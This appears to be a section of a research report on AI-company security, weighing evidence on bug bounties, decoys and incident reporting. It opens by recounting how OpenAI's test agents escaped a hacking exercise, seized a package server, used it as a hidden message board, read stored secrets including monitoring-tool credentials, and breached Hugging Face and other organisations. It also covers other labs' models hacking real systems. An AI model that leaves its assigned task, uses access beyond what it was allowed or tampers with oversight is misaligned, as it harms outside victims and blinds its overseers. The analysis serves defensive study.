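| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's failure, and staff found that an intruder had administrator control | Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July | 6 days |

The June alert was timely, as agents had gained administrator control of the package server only the previous evening. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. Their diagnosis was essentially right, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents kept working until their activity overloaded the server a week later.

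One possible reason for this decision is that the test asked agents to hack, so signs of hacking had an innocent explanation. The responders needed to ask whether the agents were attacking the targets they had been given, and a message board on the package server was good evidence that they weren't.

The information also didn't reach everyone who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June, but OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the board or its significance. Staff therefore treated the problem on 5 July as a break-in at one server. They removed the shared password, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board.

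OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, on 6 July. This prompt, coordinated disclosure should help other companies that run the software. But fixing one flaw did little to stop the agents. They were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and over the following days they exploited other unknown flaws in Artifactory.

OpenAI's published timeline shows no further alert until 19 July, six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. OpenAI had software that reads the reasoning a model writes while it works and looks for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this incident. The alert would also have helped only if OpenAI had responded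 differently from how it did on 27 June.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July flagged unusual use of credentials on the package server. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine underneath the package server. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An intruder might use such credentials to interfere with the alarms, a danger RAND warned of.

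On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. According to Willison, who reconstructed the events from a talk by OpenAI, OpenAI discovered its responsibility by trying to warn Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

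OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their outside review doesn't cover the most important missed warnings. Information about what staff knew in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

### A missing signal and an ignored one

These failures call for different remedies. Between 8 and 13 July, too little information seems to have reached the people at OpenAI who could act, so better detection would have helped. On 27 June, OpenAI had the information and let the test continue. Hugging Face had the signals, but nobody combined them quickly enough.

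A company should know whether its main problem is detecting intrusions or acting on the signals they produce, because this determines which improvement would stop more of them. If 80% of intrusions produce a signal and staff act in time on 25% of those signals, the company stops 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of intrusions. Adding decoys that raise the detection rate to 95% would increase that share only to about 24%. Getting staff to act in time on half of the signals would increase it to 40%, without any new sensors. If instead staff already acted in time on 90% of signals but only 20% of intrusions produced one, the company should spend its money on detection.

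Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. In the most severe cases, it expects the people alerted to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the responders would have had to stop the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

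The two half-hours add up to one hour, much less than the 13 hours the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face. The rule will be harder to follow if false alarms are common, because each one could halt expensive research. Staff under pressure to keep tests running may also become too willing to dismiss alarms as false. OpenAI will therefore need alarms that are usually right, which supporters of decoys say is the main advantage of using them.

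### Decoys, bounties and outside reports in the published accounts

OpenAI, in its technical report, and Hugging Face, in its disclosure of 16 July, both credit monitoring for unusual activity with discovering the intrusion. Neither company credits a decoy, a bounty or an outsider's vulnerability report.

In its report, OpenAI mentions decoys only as part of the remedy. It lists "deception-based tripwires" among the new ways of detecting attacks on its research systems but doesn't describe them. Such tripwires could work well against agents like these, which collected passwords wherever they could and tried them. On 10 July, for example, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and posted them for the other agents.

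Suppose OpenAI had planted 20 fake passwords among the 956 real secrets that the agents read on 19 July, and the agents had tried 50 of the 976 at random. The chance that they would have tried at least one fake, and so set off an alarm, would have been about 65%. With only one fake, it would have been about 5%. The agents could have warned one another about a fake, but usually only after one of them had tried it and set off the alarm.

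A tripwire might also have made the June decision easier. An agent in a hacking test may have an innocent reason to scan a network, but it has no good reason to use a password for a system outside the test. This is speculative, since nobody has published a test of decoys against these agents, and staff could have explained away a decoy alarm too.

Outsiders discovered part of the campaign much later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, based on Reuters reporting, says that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. Other researchers agreed that this looked like an attempt to find weaknesses in the network, but there was no evidence that it had led to a breach. OpenAI's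 August report had mentioned the theft of a user's credential on 13 May, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than the report described.

Wiedermann-Moeller believes catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the July breach. He may be right, because an attack on another company is harder to dismiss than a message on an internal server. But OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet without permission in late May, and this didn't lead to a response strong enough to prevent the breach. Another warning would have helped only if it had reached someone willing to stop the work.

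His discovery also shows that outsiders can report intrusions as well as flaws. Bug bounties mostly pay for vulnerabilities that a company can fix, and someone who finds traces of an attack may have no vulnerability to submit. A channel that also accepts reports of suspicious activity could help a company whose agents can reach other people's systems, since the victims may see activity that the company's own monitoring misses.

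### Agents in other organisations' systems

AI companies' agents have also breached other organisations, though these cases are evidence about how agents are monitored rather than about break-ins at AI companies. During the July campaign, OpenAI's agents used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and an account on another service that OpenAI doesn't name. The Straits Times reports that outside researchers have linked the agents to further incidents, including one at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and that OpenAI acknowledged some of them only after others had made them public. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the three breaches happened during badly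 configured tests that went back to April, and that Anthropic announced them on 30 July. Months can therefore pass before the public hears that an agent has left its test, even when the company has records of what the agent did.

### Copying Claude

The large-scale copying of Claude was a different sort of attack, because the people behind it used the service as customers do. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

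Anthropic again relied mainly on its own monitoring. It identified the campaigns from internet addresses and other account data, and in some cases information from other companies helped confirm who was responsible. This approach is close to RAND's advice to look for patterns across all users. A campaign whose accounts shared fewer addresses or behaved less uniformly would be harder to find, so the total may leave out the most careful copiers.

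### Which intrusions become known

The table near the start of this section can list only discovered intrusions, which are not typical of all intrusions. OpenAI's agents were conspicuous because they scanned a network, overloaded a server and carried out 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July alone, more than five a minute. A spy who logs in with a stolen password once a week and copies a few files would leave far less to notice.

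Suppose AI companies suffer 30 intrusions, of which 20 are noisy and 10 are quiet. If monitoring catches 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, the companies will know about 18 noisy intrusions and one quiet one. Anyone who studies the 19 known cases will conclude that quiet intrusions are rare, although they make up a third of the total. Monitoring will also look excellent, because the known cases include none of the 11 intrusions it missed.

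A company may also know about an intrusion and keep it private. In early 2023, a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the theft only in July 2024, from the New York Times. Executives had decided not to announce it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. An AI company could still keep a theft of research secrets private today if no law or contract required it to disclose the theft.

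A disclosed case may be easier to reconstruct than most intrusions. OpenAI had records of what its agents did and of the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine the agents had used as a base, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The victim of an intelligence service would rarely get either kind of record. Without them, Hugging Face would have known less about how the intruder got in and might never have learned who it was.

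This bias also hides the successes of bounties and decoys. Bounties help companies fix flaws before an intrusion, so the flaw in ChatGPT's shared links that OpenAI fixed in October will never appear on a list of break-ins. If a decoy exposes an intruder within ten minutes and the company removes him, the company may have no stolen data to announce, and it has a good reason not to reveal where the decoy was. The absence of bounties and decoys from the published accounts is therefore weak evidence against them. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had said that they had decoys where the agents went and that the agents avoided them.

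OpenAI may soon be able to collect this kind of evidence. Once its tripwires are in place, it could record how often agents in its tests touch one, whether another alarm had already gone off, and how long staff took to respond. It keeps complete records of the tests, so it could also count the agents that left their assigned task without touching a tripwire, which a company facing human intruders usually can't do.

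## Whether breaches have been shown to fall

OpenAI could use records of how often agents touch a tripwire to judge whether its decoys detect intruders, but not whether the decoys reduce breaches. Testing whether a measure reduces breaches requires counting them at companies before and after they adopt it, and at similar companies that don't.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether these defences reduce breaches at AI companies, or whether decoys reduce them at companies of any kind. One study has examined this for bug bounties, and its main result is the opposite of what supporters would expect.

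### The study that counted breaches

*Does the Outsider Help?* examines how the number of data breaches changes when a company adopts a bug bounty. Breaches rose on average but fell at highly risk-averse companies. The paper notes that bounties attract malicious hackers as well as helpful ones, which might explain the increase. Its abstract gives only the direction of these effects, not their size or the number of companies studied, so the findings are weak evidence. A 2022 conference talk by Wu, Aaltonen and Thatcher, *Are Bug Bounty Programs Equally Beneficial to All Companies?*, announced an empirical analysis of a similar question, but the published listing contains no results.

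Another, less alarming explanation for the increase is that companies may be discovering more of their breaches, since researchers can count only those that are discovered. Suppose a group of companies suffers ten breaches a year and discovers four. The companies open bounties, outsiders help them close some holes, and the number of breaches falls to eight. But the outsiders also report exposed databases and traces of earlier break-ins, so the companies now discover six of the eight. Recorded breaches have risen by 50% even though actual breaches have fallen by 20%. Decoys could distort the record even more, since their main purpose is to reveal intrusions.

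The same reasoning might explain the exception. Companies that worry a lot about risk probably already had good detection, so a bounty would reveal few extra breaches and the true fall in breaches would show up in the count. Or they may fix reported flaws faster than other companies.

Researchers could reduce the distortion by counting only breaches that become known even if the victim doesn't detect them, such as those where thieves demand a ransom or put the data up for sale. Better detection wouldn't raise that count. However, the count would leave out breaches by spies, who do neither.

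*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper on bounties, mentions more favourable figures. Companies with bounties had nine major breaches in 2019 and eight during the COVID-19 outbreak, while breaches at other companies rose from 71 to 97. At that rate of increase, the companies with bounties would have had about 12, so the apparent benefit is four breaches, which could easily be chance. The proportional change at companies with bounties was 0.65 times that at the others, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 1.8, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the companies with bounties did worse. The figures also don't show how many companies were in each group. The paper doesn't present them as proof, and describes the uncertain effectiveness of bounties as a major obstacle to their development.

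### Faster patches and earlier releases

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) cites a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues that links public disclosure of a flaw to faster patches. The study measured patch speed rather than breaches, and a fast patch prevents a breach only if customers install it before an attacker uses the flaw.

Publication also informs attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. If publication brings the patch forward by 20 days but the first attack forward by 30, customers are worse off by ten days.

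Together, the two studies support coordinated disclosure, which pressures the vendor with a deadline while giving attackers less information at the start. Neither study compares companies with a disclosure programme to companies without one.

Gal-Or and colleagues' 2024 preprint presents a mathematical model and contains no breach data. In the model, honest and malicious hackers race to find each severe flaw in a product. A bounty makes the honest hackers work harder, so they win more races, and the vendor expects to lose less from each flaw it leaves in. This makes further testing before release less worthwhile, so Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that vendors with bounties will release software earlier and with more potential vulnerabilities.

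In the preprint's introduction, the researchers say it isn't clear whether bounties improve software quality. But in the abstract they also call bounties "a valuable tool for enhancing security posture", which a hurried reader could cite as evidence that bounties improve security.

The model doesn't show whether bounties reduce breaches, because a vendor with a bounty may release its product earlier, with more flaws. Suppose that without a bounty, a vendor would release a product with ten severe flaws and attackers would find three of them (30%) first. With a bounty, attackers find only 20% first. That is two flaws if the vendor still releases the product with ten, three if it releases earlier with 15, and four if it releases with 20.

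Gal-Or and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 journal version. They now call the earlier product release a "within-model conditional implication" and say it depends in practice on whether the vendor can check reports and deploy fixes safely. They also stress that a bounty should complement a company's own testing. The effect is most plausible where an early launch is very valuable, as it generally is for leading AI developers.

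Other models give mixed results. Gal-Or and colleagues cite a model by Jiang and colleagues in which a vendor that keeps testing after release can launch earlier, with more bugs, and still have fewer failures over the product's lifetime. Zhou, Ma and Feng (2023), in *An economic analysis of third-party software reliability improvement*, modelled bounties for software that other companies sell through a platform and found that, under some conditions, the bounty made the software less reliable overall.

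Limited real-world evidence suggests that outside testers can displace a project's own. According to the 2024 preprint, Zhou and Hui found that in-house contributors did less bug reporting and less other work after the Internet Bug Bounty began. This supports the worry about complacency, although open-source contributors may behave differently from a company's salaried security staff.

### Savings and lower risk

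Companies that sell bounty programmes publish much more optimistic figures. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* puts "mitigated loss savings" at $3 billion, alongside 84,900 valid reports, which works out at about $35,000 per report. The $3 billion is an estimate of losses that didn't happen, so it depends on what attackers would have done with each flaw. Sivagnanam and colleagues explain that this is hard to know because a report's value depends partly on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company found and fixed it.

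HackerOne's *Reducing Risk With a Bug Bounty Program* examines four breaches, at British Airways, Ticketmaster, Carphone Warehouse and TalkTalk, which together cost more than $341 million. It estimates that bounties for the flaws involved would have cost between $12,340 and $42,000. The comparison assumes that an honest researcher would have found every flaw in time. It also covers only companies known to have been breached, and leaves out the bounties that other companies would have paid for flaws no attacker was going to use.

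HackerOne's survey *The 15% Advantage* (2025) links outside testing to "high-performing" security chiefs, but it relies on the chiefs' opinions of how well the testing works, and they may be judging programmes they chose themselves.

Guidewire, which makes software for insurers, compared companies that had disclosure or bounty programmes with similar companies that didn't. *The Curious Case of Hacker Bug Bounties* (Honea, 2018) reports that the companies with programmes tended to have lower risk in Guidewire's data, but it doesn't explain the method. Careful companies are more likely to start a programme and also to install patches, train staff and keep good logs, so they would probably have lower risk even if the programme did nothing.

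Selection can also work the other way, with companies starting programmes after a security incident, as Honea says Uber and Starbucks both did. This is a serious problem for before-and-after comparisons. Suppose 100 companies each have a 5% chance of a breach every year, and each opens a bounty within a year of a breach. A researcher would count 100 breaches in the year before the bounties and about five in the year after, a fall of 95%, even if the bounties had no effect.

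A bounty programme may be worth its cost even if its effect on breaches is too small to measure. The average HackerOne programme cost about $84,000 a year in Walshe and Simpson's data, and Honea cites an average cost of $3.62 million for a data breach. At those prices, the programme pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by 2.3 percentage points, for example from 5% to 2.7%. If a breach would cost the company $85 million, the average for HackerOne's four cases, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

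### The British trials of decoys

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials to collect better evidence on decoys. Greenberg reported that it wanted to establish where "cyber deception" is useful and how well it works on a national scale. The trials involved 121 organisations and 14 commercial suppliers, and included ten product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial control equipment. *Cyber deception trials* (NCSC, December 2025) describes the first lessons.

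According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key*, the NCSC spoke to users and analysed results to learn whether decoys help defenders see activity on their networks, search for hidden intruders and influence attackers' behaviour. Most of the organisations thought decoys could be valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of threat. The NCSC concluded that decoys can work, but found a lack of "outcome-based metrics" to show whether they improved security.

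The published accounts of the trials give no figures for breaches avoided or intrusions caught sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports the agency's explanation that such metrics aren't always easy to produce and need development. The trials are therefore good evidence that many kinds of organisation see a use for decoys, but weak evidence about whether decoys reduce breaches. The NCSC doesn't appear to have published outcome figures since then.

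The agency also warned that a badly configured decoy may fail to detect anything and give its owner "a false sense of security". For example, a company might send its decoy's alarms to the mailbox of an employee who has left. It would then see no alarms even if someone had broken in, and might therefore spend less on other defences. A decoy can also give an intruder a way in if a security team sets up a weak server as bait but forgets to separate it from the rest of the network.

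Networks change, so somebody has to keep updating the decoys. The NCSC also found that many organisations don't know where to start with decoys and would benefit from impartial advice. Suppliers use inconsistent terms, which makes their products hard to compare. About 90% of the organisations preferred not to advertise that they used decoys, despite evidence that a vague warning can make attackers less effective.

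Some suppliers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the trials than the NCSC did. Horizon3.ai, which took part in them, wrote in *Beyond the Perimeter* that the trials provided "impartial, real-world validation" of the method. The NCSC concluded that decoys are a missed opportunity but "not a magic fix". In a report on its wider programme of national defences, it acknowledged that gaps in the evidence make it hard to be definitive about impact.

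### Why a direct test needs hundreds of companies

Breaches are rare enough that a study needs a very large number of companies to detect even a big change. Suppose a typical company has a 5% chance of a breach each year and a new defence halves this to 2.5%. Researchers measure the size of such a study in firm-years, where one firm-year is one company observed for one year. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly chances without and with the defence, each group needs roughly

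(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

firm-years. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing an effect that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these numbers, the formula becomes

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0244) ÷ 0.000625 ≈ 900.

There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. If six of them had the defence and six didn't, the study would take 150 years. There would be a 63% chance that its first year passed without a breach in either group.

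| Yearly chance of a breach, without and with the defence | Firm-years needed in each group | Years needed with six developers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 33 |
| 5% and 1% | 280 | 47 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 | 150 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 | 1,100 |
| 5% and 4.9% | 740,000 | 120,000 |

The last row shows the reduction that would justify a bounty at a company with $85 million to lose. Nobody knows the true yearly risk at AI developers. If it is closer to 20%, the study would be easier but would still take decades.

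The formula also treats every firm-year as independent. A single attack on a shared supplier could hit several developers in the same month, so a real study would need more data than the table suggests. A comparison group would also be hard to find, since almost all companies that build models already have some reporting channel, and none is likely to close it for research.

Tests of this kind are possible in industries with more organisations. Zhang (2022), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Information Security*, followed American hospitals for six years to see whether joining a network for sharing patient records made breaches more likely. Zhang matched similar hospitals and compared the change in breach risk at those that joined with the change at those that didn't. The yearly chance of a breach fell by 1.7 percentage points after a hospital joined, a reduction of 34%, which implies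 a starting rate of about 5%.

Hacking incidents and breaches of computer systems fell, while physical breaches, such as stolen equipment, and breaches by insiders didn't change significantly. This makes it more likely that membership improved computer security, because if hospitals had just become better run overall, the other breaches would probably have fallen too. Another essay in the same dissertation covers bug bounties, but it is a mathematical model of how to make them cost-effective.

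A study like Zhang's could include far more companies than the dozen leading developers. In its latest annual report, HackerOne counted 1,121 programmes that cover AI or have received a valid report about it, more than three times as many as the year before. Most of the companies running these programmes presumably use AI without building frontier models, so the results would apply better to a hijacked customer-service agent than to the theft of a leading model's weights.

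### Tests that don't have to wait for breaches

Researchers need far fewer cases if they measure something that happens more often than breaches. A company can hire attackers to break in on a date that its security team doesn't know. The company knows when each staged intrusion began, so it can measure exactly how long the attackers went undetected (the dwell time) and see which intrusions its staff missed entirely.

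If decoys raised the share of staged intruders caught within a month from 30% to 60%, a dozen developers could detect the improvement by running seven exercises each, using decoys in half of the total, and pooling the results. The results would show whether decoys speed up detection of the attackers the developers hired, so some of those attackers would need to use a real employee's login and already know where the model weights are.

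Honeytokens are cheap enough for a randomised trial on real intruders. The NCSC plans to deploy two million of them. It could give 1,000 honeytokens each to 1,000 organisations chosen at random, and make another 1,000 wait a year for theirs. The first year would provide 1,000 firm-years per group, slightly more than the 900 needed to detect a fall in the annual breach rate from 5% to 2.5%.

The agency's trial should count serious losses, such as stolen customer records, rather than every successful login by an intruder, because honeytokens don't keep anybody out. Honeytokens would also reveal thefts that would go unnoticed in the group without them. To correct for this, investigators could examine a random sample of organisations from both groups at the end of the year, using the same methods and without knowing which had honeytokens.

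For bounties, the easiest substitute for breach counts to collect is the time a company takes to fix a reported flaw. *Experience and Efficiency in Vulnerability Resolution* (2024) finds that companies fix flaws faster as they gain experience with bounties, but only once they have a moderate amount of it. The paper suggests that companies may at first rely too much on lessons from one hacker that don't apply to the next.

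Fixing a flaw quickly leaves attackers less time to find it. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw each day, the chance of discovery is 3.9% over 40 days, compared with 0.8% over eight. Faster repair lowers the risk only if attackers are looking for flaws of this kind. Published repair times are also easy to manipulate. A company could improve its average by rejecting difficult reports, so it should publish how many it rejects and how old the unresolved ones are.

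Publishing the figures might improve behaviour. Gal-Or and colleagues describe a field study by Tang and Whinston, who found that publicly naming and ranking organisations with negligent security made them less negligent. Some organisations that weren't on the list also improved.

Compulsory incident reports would help provide the evidence that only victims can see. Longpre and colleagues point to Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and to the US AI Action Plan as early moves towards requiring them. A rule that covers only incidents with visible harm could miss the quiet copying of a model's weights, so it would need to mention theft explicitly. Each report should state when the intruder got in, when and how the breach was discovered, whether decoys lay on the intruder's route, and whether anyone had already reported the flaw.

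With those details, researchers could repeat the check that makes Zhang's result persuasive. A bounty can prevent break-ins through flaws in the software it covers, but it has little effect on telephone scams or stolen laptops. If break-ins through covered software fell after companies adopted bounties and the other kinds did not, the bounties would be a likely cause. If all of them fell, a larger security budget would be a better explanation.
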